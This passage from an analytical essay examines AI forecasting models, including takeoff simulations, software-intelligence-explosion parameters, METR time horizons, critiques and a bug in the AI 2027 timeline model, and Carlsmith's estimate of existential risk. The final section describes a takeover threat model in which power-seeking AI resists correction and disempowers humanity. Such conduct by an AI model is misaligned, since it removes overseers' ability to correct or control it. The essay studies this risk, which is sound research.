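3. Full automation therefore needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP (10^27 × 10^5.3), where the original model had 10^36.

| Change to Davidson's settings | Date of full automation |
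|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Newer growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New starting value only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Changing only the guess brings the date forward by eight years, and changing only the measured growth rates brings it forward by a little over five. Changing the guess after the growth rates removes six more years, while changing the growth rates after the guess removes between three and four more. The guess therefore matters more in either order. Crox called the guess the more debatable change and credited the growth data with about half of the total. Summaries of the re-run leave this out, so readers can easily conclude that new measurements brought the date forward by a decade.

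Most of the eight years come from Crox's judgment that the systems of 2024 could already automate more than 1% of tasks. The exact percentage matters less, because moving from 1% to 10% changes the compute requirement by about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the newer rate. But on Davidson's original scale, automating even 1% of tasks takes about 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times what Crox attributed to the 2024 systems.

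In Davidson's own earlier tests, lowering the median training requirement by five orders of magnitude moved the median date from 2043 to 2034, or about two years for each order of magnitude. Crox lowered the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the date moved eight years earlier, which is nearly the same rate.

The re-run's best-known date, 2030, comes from a separate spreadsheet, not directly from the simulation. Crox thought growth would slow because training runs would become too expensive, so he wrote three scenarios in the spreadsheet and set the growth rates by hand. The spreadsheet also leaves out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation.

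| Scenario | AI research tasks automated by 2024 systems | Gap from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | No slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders of magnitude | Modest slowdown | 2027–28 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders of magnitude | Serious slowdown | About 2035 |

The mean of the three dates is about 2030. The aggressive scenario has failed, since AI has not automated every task by the end of 2026. In the central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research by now. If AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, as Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November 2026 report, Davidson's formulas imply that the automated share was between 16% and 41%. That fits the central scenario, but the range is too wide to confirm the 2.5% figure for 2024.

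Readers who compare accounts of these models will also find growth rates that do not match:

| Who gives the figure | What it describes | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Crox | Davidson's original settings | 2.5× |
| Davidson | Human investment alone, early and then late in takeoff | 5×, then 2.5× |
| Alexander, 2023 | The early years of Davidson's median scenario | About 10× |
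| Alexander, 2026 | Cotra's inputs | 3.6× |
| Crox | Epoch AI's newer data | About 12× |
| Alexander, 2026 | Epoch AI's newer data | 10.7× |

The two figures for the newer data are close enough not to matter. But Crox and Alexander differ by a factor of four on the annual growth rate in Davidson's own model, which Alexander described in 2023 on Astral Codex Ten. Neither rate, held constant, gives the model's date of 2040. The largest training run of 2022 used about 10^24 FLOP, which left 12 orders of magnitude to cover. Growing tenfold a year would cover them by 2034, and growing 2.5-fold a year would take until about 2052. The simulation reaches 2040 because growth changes along the way, first when investors recognize AI's value and again when AI does much of the research.

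### When AI research speeds itself up

Davidson thought AI would probably become superintelligent within a year of reaching human level, mainly through better software. Eth and Davidson (2025) examined that claim in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They assumed that hardware stays the same and AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same computers do more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

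Which effect wins depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The threshold is r = 1, and the reason takes four steps:

1. One doubling of efficiency requires 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so the total effort ever spent must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The extra effort needed for each new doubling grows by the same factor. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before.
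3. Efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes a month, a roughly thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes the following times:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
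|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |

At r = 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a little over nine months, so it must stop being accurate before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to the limits of software as an input, along with r and the initial speed-up from automation.

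Most of the debate is about whether r exceeds 1, but over a limited stretch the pace of progress doesn't change abruptly at that value. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten months at r = 1 and about two years at r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes only two weeks, the same improvement at r = 0.8 takes about one year. The initial speed-up therefore deserves as much scrutiny as r, and the evidence for it is thin. A critic commenting on the forum version of Forethought's paper pointed out that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

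Published estimates of r are mostly somewhat above 1. Davidson's 2023 model used 1.25, and Epoch AI's estimate for the training of image-recognition systems is about 1.4. Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates all exceeded 1, but the uncertainty was large enough that r could be on either side of that threshold.

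The measurements behind these numbers are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field. This misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which were developed in computer vision and later used in language models. For output, they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent data on software research are rare.

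Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. As growth rates in natural logarithms, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. They gave computation a weight of 0.67, their estimate of its share of research spending. This puts r just below the threshold:

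r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

### Whether scarce computation stops the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the past it grew along with the number of researchers, but in a software-only explosion it stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows rapidly. Ho and Whitfill accounted for this with the standard Cobb-Douglas formula from economics, in which adding labour always helps, but helps less if computing power doesn't grow too. Only labour, which makes up a third of research input, then increases, so the effective r falls to a third of its former value. All their estimates drop below 1. For example, an r of 1.2 becomes 0.4, and the feedback loop dies out after a few doublings.

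With their OpenAI figures, computation would have to account for less than about 16% of research input for the loop to keep accelerating, and they estimated 59–75%. But the result also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which was the input that misled Cotra. Repeating their calculation with the competing estimates of that rate gives:

| Algorithmic progress per year | r when computation grows too | r when computation is fixed |
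|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 16× | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| 60× | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Only the highest estimate crosses the threshold with computation fixed, and it may not hold at the frontier.

Some economists expect a harder limit, because no amount of labour can replace missing experiments. Davidson examined this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a parameter, ρ (rho), that is negative when a shortage of one input holds back the other. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, though that would still allow 30 years of progress at the old pace in one year. If labour and computation have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which gives 32 at −0.2, only four at −0.5 and about 1,000 at −0.1. Nobody has measured ρ for AI research well enough to tell these values apart.

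Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate from data how well labour can replace computation. In their baseline model, labour replaces computation easily, so an intelligence explosion could occur. In their second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace computation at all. Their data did not settle which model is right. That depends on whether progress requires experiments close to the size of the largest training runs.

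One objection to a strict ceiling is historical. The ratio of labour to computation in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude, and if ρ were strongly negative, the scarcer input should have nearly halted progress, but it did not. Davidson accepted this as an argument for a ρ above −0.2, but thought it weaker if researchers need experiments near the frontier's scale. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of computers could run more and more of them.

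Papers from 2026 have made the models more detailed without settling the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computation used for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new systems, and explains how a shortage of any one could weaken the self-improvement loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes technology that makes AI labour cheaper from technology that lets AI do tasks only people could do before. Estimates of r usually count only the first, although even a huge number of GPT-2 copies would contribute little to research. This second paper deliberately omits shortages of computation.

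Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers can learn little more from existing data and should run experiments. One experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The most informative tests may need as much computation as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

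### The case for a slower result

In his *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Trent Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop in Davidson's model but gave five reasons to expect later dates. He also questioned what the final threshold means. A trader who earns $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000 makes a bank less profit than a program that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary. The bank should replace the trader, although the trader is better at the job. AI that can profitably automate every task may therefore still be worse than people at many of them, so forecasters should not treat profitable automation and better-than-human performance as the same milestone.

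Kannegieter's argument about reasoning has fared worst. He claimed that the methods of the time could not produce abstract reasoning, and that automation would have to wait for new breakthroughs. He cited a puzzle test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, on which the best program scored 31% and people averaged 84%. AI systems have since scored far higher. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson reported that leading systems beat human experts on some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, though people still gained more from extra time. Even if the reasoning models that followed his argument count as the breakthrough he thought necessary, they arrived soon after he made it.

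He also expected a shortage of good training data. He cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out by 2026, and he feared that AI-written text would spoil what remained. Progress has not stalled, and developers have turned to reinforcement learning and AI-generated data, which Davidson had suggested might be better than random text from the internet.

Kannegieter's economic argument was partly right but affected the date less than he thought. He doubted that automating half of all tasks would double GDP, because displaced workers may not find equally productive jobs, and he argued that slower growth would leave less money for AI. Davidson agreed that his own GDP assumptions were unrealistic, but replied that the share of GDP invested in AI matters more than the size of GDP. Companies did go on to increase their spending on training about 2.5-fold a year without an economic boom.

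Kannegieter also warned that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where one company makes most advanced chips, could cause a delay of about 20 months. Experts surveyed in April 2023 put the chance of an attack within a year at 24% on average, and none occurred. He also cited a prediction market's 30% chance of an invasion by 2030. Multiplying that by 20 months gives an average delay of six months, but the actual delay would be either about 20 months or zero, so a modeller does better to forecast the two cases separately.

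Kannegieter's strongest objection was that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way more than Davidson's model assumes. The model raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling the effort raises output by 62%. Kannegieter preferred a power nearer 0.1, based on a 2020 study of machine learning research, at which doubling the effort raises output by only 7%. This change moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who repeated the test with other settings found a delay of only two or three years. The effect on takeoff itself is larger, since Alexander found that a value near zero was one of the few ways to remove the explosion from the model.

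Davidson replied that part of the penalty would not apply to AI, because a growing field has to hire weaker researchers, while copies of an AI system are all equally capable. Companies could also run fewer copies at higher speed if working in parallel is inefficient. Later work has still taken up the objection. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual equations allow almost instant progress if enough researchers join at once, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that useful research effort is limited by the tools available for dividing and coordinating work, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computation at once. If such tools keep improving, a fixed penalty of either 0.7 or 0.1 would be wrong.

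## Testing the curve and the code: the AI 2027 timeline model

The timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 starts from a measured trend in what AI systems can do, whereas Davidson and Crox had to guess how much computation full automation would take. That gives the model a firmer starting value, but its forecast date also depends on the curve used to extend the trend and on the code that computes it, and outsiders found faults in both.

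### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR developed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from ones that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, to ones that take many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the average time of successful attempts as the task's length. They then had 13 AI models released since 2019 try each task, about eight times per model.

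For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes β close to 1. It therefore had about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

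The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of only about three and a half months, but there were few of them.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works unattended for two hours or can do whatever a professional does in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people who set the task lengths to new hires, who are skilled but don't know the project. When METR tested its own contractors on real problems in its software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Partly for these reasons, the horizon needed to replace a company's programmers remains a guess.

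### Two routes to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that would do coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computation.

Their first method extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. The horizon grows until it reaches a threshold, which Jurkovic set at 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but he raised the figure to 10 years on METR's tasks because they leave out many difficulties. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. The method then adds about four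 months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the public does. Finally, it shortens the remaining time to account for AI's help with research. Both forecasters got a median date in 2027.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended AI research tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human would average 1.5, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed what a system at that level would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch did the same.

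| Gap still to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

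The resulting median dates were 2028, 2027 and 2032. FutureSearch was the most optimistic of the three about the time horizon, the gap with the best data. Its later date comes entirely from the other rows, most of which rest on intuition. FutureSearch's forecasters added another year in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* for events outside the model, such as government intervention or trouble at the leading companies.

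*Comments on AI 2027* objects to this method more generally, on the grounds that people are poor at listing the abilities a job requires, so new gaps tend to appear once AI has closed the old ones. A participant in the same discussion conceded that the method resembles past mistakes, such as treating chess as a test of general intelligence, but argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. The "anything else" row allows only three to 15 months for surprises.

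In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both methods, after reading the code as well as the text. Titotal showed that the simulation never used the S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench. The simulation instead drew the date from ranges the forecasters had set by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date was about half a year earlier than the curve's. Titotal also objected that it is hard to tell where scores will level off while they are still rising. The fit had assumed a ceiling of 2.0, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the scores would never reach 1.5.

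Lifland and his co-authors defended the assumed ceiling and the judgment-based adjustment, but agreed that the text had been unclear and corrected it. They also largely accepted that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and later dropped it.

### What a shrinking doubling time does

The larger dispute was about the first method. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, while in superexponential growth each takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%, and in those runs of the model each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

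If the first doubling takes five months, the next ones take 4.5 months, 4.05 months and so on. The total time for n doublings is

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 50 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 50 months.

| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 25 months | 20 months |
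| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 50 months | 33 months |
| 15 | About 33,000-fold | 75 months | 40 months |
| 20 | About a million-fold | 100 months | 44 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 50 months |

If the present horizon is 32 times shorter than METR estimates, a threshold that seems ten doublings away is really 15 away. The five extra doublings delay reaching it by 25 months if growth is exponential, but by only seven months if growth is superexponential.

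The same arithmetic means that the threshold hardly affects the forecast, although it is the input the forecasters knew least about. With the model's doubling time of 4.5 months, going from the low end of Lifland's range (one month) to the high end (1,200 years) takes 62 months on the exponential curve and 13 months on the superexponential one. The forecast depends mainly on the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, which gives the time until the horizon becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 100 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and after 33 months if each is 15% shorter.

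Titotal pointed out that on this curve the horizon becomes infinite on the same date even if AI starts from a horizon of one nanosecond. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the whole simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

The forecasters replied that the test shortened the starting horizon but should also have lengthened the doubling time. They think doublings get easier because longer tasks draw on more general skills, so an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier, slower part of the same curve. By that reasoning, a horizon 32 times shorter adds five earlier doublings of 5.6 to 8.5 months each, for a total delay of 35 months, which is longer than under exponential growth.

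This is a good answer if the AI really is less capable, but a weaker one if METR has measured the horizon wrongly, for example because its contractors were slow. Relabelling the tasks with corrected times would not lengthen the doubling time METR observed.

Titotal also complained that the model treated both the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% as exact. The forecasters doubted that giving the starting horizon a range would matter much. Lifland had already given the 10% a range in a May 2025 update, which moved the median by only one month.

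One of titotal's readers noticed that, because the model mixes the curves, widening the uncertainty about exponential growth would make the median earlier. Nearly all the superexponential runs finish before nearly all the exponential ones. Since 45% of the runs are superexponential, the median falls only about a ninth of the way into the exponential runs, and wider uncertainty makes the fastest of those runs even faster.

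### Whether the horizon has to bend upwards

The forecast gave several reasons for expecting superexponential growth, and titotal found all of them weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after training, and a more recent model after about one. But this means GPT-4 was ready earlier than its release date suggests, so progress between the two was slower than it looks. Lifland and his co-authors withdrew the argument.

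Another reason was the faster growth since 2024. Titotal replied that this could equally be a temporary jump or a new, steady rate. The forecasters agreed that it was not strong evidence and said they relied more on two conceptual arguments.

The first of these is that the horizon must eventually become infinite. Kwa and colleagues had made this point: an AI that can do every task a human expert can, at the required success rate, has no longest task. If such a system is built, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. Titotal objected that only a superintelligence could do a task that would take a graduate 1,000 years. The forecasters answered that a time horizon compares AI with people, so the AI only has to succeed where a person given enough time would. Lifland imagined human programmers sped up 100-fold. If a person has a 2% chance of completing some enormous project,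 there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds, provided the programmers can recognise success.

The second argument is that long projects rely on skills that carry over from one to another. A two-minute task mostly tests specialised knowledge, while a project lasting months mostly tests planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Going from one month to two should therefore take less progress than going from one day to two, and under the 10% rule it takes 37% less. Titotal doubted this because an amateur can often get through a week's job with tutorials but a year's job needs experience, and because AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

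Titotal later added that, with the model's central values, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Neither computation nor data would grow much in that time, and the model already counts AI's help with research separately, so it is unclear what would cause such a jump.

After this exchange, the forecasters said they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. But the infinite-horizon argument only shows that growth must become superexponential at some point before AI matches people at everything. It could stay exponential until the horizon is several months long, which is past Jurkovic's threshold. Starting superexponential growth at 15 minutes depends on the argument about skills, and Lifland's own experience of programming suggested to him that the effect becomes large only at weeks to months. His May update already allowed for this by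 starting only a quarter of the runs superexponentially and making the switch more likely as the horizon grew. This change alone delayed the median by five months.

### The backcast and the bug

The forecasters had not run the model backwards before publishing it. Titotal did. The procedure takes little time:

1. Start from the latest measured value and keep every growth assumption in the model.
2. Run time backwards. Exponential growth halves the horizon at a fixed interval. In the superexponential case, each earlier doubling takes 1/0.9 times as long as the one after it.
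3. Compare the result with the measured values on past dates, and check the model's intermediate quantities as well as its final output.

The third step exposed the error. The model multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by a factor for AI's help with research, set at about 1.1 for early 2025. Without help from AI, the factor is 1 by definition. In titotal's backcast, it was about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI slowed research that year.

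The cause was a short piece of code that filled in values between today's speedup factor and the factor for a superhuman coder, which Lifland put at 8.5. He had meant only the extra speed, the part above 1, to grow by a constant percentage, but the program applied the growth to the whole factor.

| Position on the path to a superhuman coder | Factor as coded | Factor as intended |
|---|---|---|
| The same distance back as halfway is forward | 0.40 | 1.01 |
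| Early 2025 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The two versions agree at the start and end of the forecast, where a modeller is most likely to look. In between, the coded version overstates how much AI helps, which makes the forecast date too early. Fixing the code moved Lifland's median nine months later.

The bug also spoiled the comparison with past horizons. Titotal's backcast fitted the data poorly in the superexponential case and tolerably in the exponential one. Fixing the bug made the superexponential fit much better and the exponential fit worse. A simplified calculation that leaves out AI's help shows why. GPT-3, released 57 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has an 80% horizon of about two seconds in METR's data.

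| Growth assumption | Horizon it implies for GPT-3 | Months from early 2025 to Jurkovic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 0.14 seconds | 45 |
| Superexponential, starting at 4.5 months | 4 seconds | 29 |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 3 seconds | 70 |

Suppose a bug makes all past progress a fifth too slow. The first curve then gives 0.8 seconds, closer to the measured two seconds, while the second gives nine, further away. The exponential case had looked acceptable because its doubling time was too short for the past, and the bug partly hid this error by slowing past progress. The forecasters admitted that the corrected superexponential curve's good fit was largely luck too, since they had not checked it in advance.

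The backcast is evidence against a constant doubling time of 4.5 months over the whole period, but it can't distinguish the superexponential curve from the slow exponential one. In the table, those two curves differ by one second in 2020 but reach the threshold more than three years apart.

The two-second measurement is also questionable. METR could test the earliest models only on a separate set of tasks that take under a minute. The forecasters thought GPT-3's true 80% horizon was essentially zero, so they gave little weight to any point before GPT-3.5. That is reasonable, but without those points the backcast covers only about two years.

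A stricter test is to fit the curve to part of the data and predict the rest. Kwa and colleagues came close to doing this. They first measured models from 2023 onwards on the longer tasks and got a doubling time of 191 days. They then wrote the short tasks, tested the older models, and got 212 days for the whole period. The agreement supports a steady exponential trend up to early 2025. But a line fitted only to the 2024 models would have failed this test badly, so the result depends on which years the modeller chooses to fit.

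### Several curves through the same points

Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. Both followed the points almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then set out six ways of continuing the trend, without endorsing any of them.

| How the trend continues | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
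|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast rate of 2024–25 stays constant | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, without an infinite point | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate stays constant | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit well on their own blog, but they disagreed with titotal about what to do next. Titotal thought that 11 data points could not support a model with nine or more parameters. The forecasters replied that they would otherwise have had to adjust a simpler model by intuition, and nobody could have inspected that adjustment.

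More data have narrowed the choice only a little. METR reports that through March 2025 an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. This is evidence against an early, strong bend, but not against a mild or later one. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 after it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. For the whole period since 2019, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days, with a slightly less straight trend line than before. These results fit either a gradual acceleration or a single change to a faster constant rate.

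Measurement error hides the difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a model's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model measured by then, was 12 hours, but it fell to about seven when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Detecting a bend in the curve requires comparing one year's growth with the next. At a doubling time of 131 days, a year contains 2.8 doublings. If the latest horizon is off by up to a factor of two, the true number could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.8, which corresponds to a doubling time between 204 and 96 days.

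Errors that affect all models alike, such as those from unusually easy tasks, don't distort the growth rate, but errors near the top of the range of task lengths do, because they affect only the strongest models. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The six curves differ most at horizons of months and years, where there are no tasks to test them.

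### How far the corrections moved the forecast

Many readers knew the model only from a graph on the *AI 2027* website, but titotal discovered that the model had not produced that graph. Lifland had run out of time and drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last. That curve had its own bug, which made it rise too steeply in 2025. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had presented new METR results as tentative support for the forecast because the results fell near the curve.

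The forecasters apologised, labelled the graph and added real runs of the model to it. They also pointed out that the model's central run had lower horizons for 2025 than the drawn curve, so the new results would have looked like stronger support if they had used that run instead. That may be true of the speed of growth, but, as they acknowledged, the results are hardly evidence that the growth was superexponential.

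The largest correction did not come from titotal or from the argument about the curve. Peter Johnson, another outside reviewer, had suggested or inspired the changes in Lifland's May update. These are their effects on the median of the time horizon method, together with the later bug fix:

| Change | Delay to the median |
|---|---|
| Modelling diminishing returns to software research | 13 months |
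| Letting the superexponential bend start later | 5 months |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months |
| Uncertainty about the 10% | 1 month |
| Raising software's share of progress from 50% to 55% | −1 month |
| All May changes, run together | 18 months |
| Fixing the bug that titotal's backcast exposed | 9 months |

Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

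Titotal called the model bad and its curve barely justified. The forecasters considered corrections of this size normal in a young field and thought a 30% chance still supported their main claim, that 2027 was a serious possibility. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The 30% figure still depends heavily on the curve. Before the bug fix, the updated models gave roughly 25–40% by the end of 2027, and Lifland said that someone confident that the horizon's doubling time has no built-in tendency to shrink should expect a much lower figure, though still above 10%. Lifland and colleagues later estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but a constant, fast doubling time could also produce that pace.

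## Checking multiplied probabilities: estimates of existential risk

A timeline model can start from a measured trend, but nobody has a data series on AI catastrophes, so forecasters estimate the probability of each condition a catastrophe would require and multiply these probabilities together. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions already hold, which people find hard to imagine properly.

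### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. He examined one way this could happen, in which an AI system with slightly wrong goals tries to take power from people and resists correction because more money, computers and influence help with almost any goal.

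His argument concerns what he called APS systems, which outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
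| **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| **Harmful failures:** some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| **Disempowerment:** nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
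| **Catastrophe:** this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the timelines figure from his own forecast, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. He was unsure about incentives because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work. He found alignment difficulty the hardest to judge. Developers select systems by their behaviour and cannot directly control the systems' goals, but training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress.

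If alignment proved that difficult, he expected less careful developers to take the risk and pressure the others, but he thought smaller accidents would come first and serve as warnings. He gave disempowerment only a 40% chance because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In a May 2022 note he raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell from the note which ones had changed.

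Small changes to the inputs are enough to produce a revision of that size:

| Change to Carlsmith's values | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Incentives raised by 10 points | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty raised by 10 points | 6.4% |
| Every premise except catastrophe raised by 10 points | 12.0% |
| Every premise except catastrophe lowered by 10 points | 1.8% |

Adding ten percentage points increases a 40% premise by a quarter and an 80% premise by an eighth, so the total is most sensitive to the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% on questions like these, yet errors of that size in the same direction change the total nearly sevenfold. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

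### Where the reviewers disagreed

Carlsmith's reviewers, who included philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, gave their own probabilities for the same premises. Eight reviewers' estimates appear below with Carlsmith's.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Harmful failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
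| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
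| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

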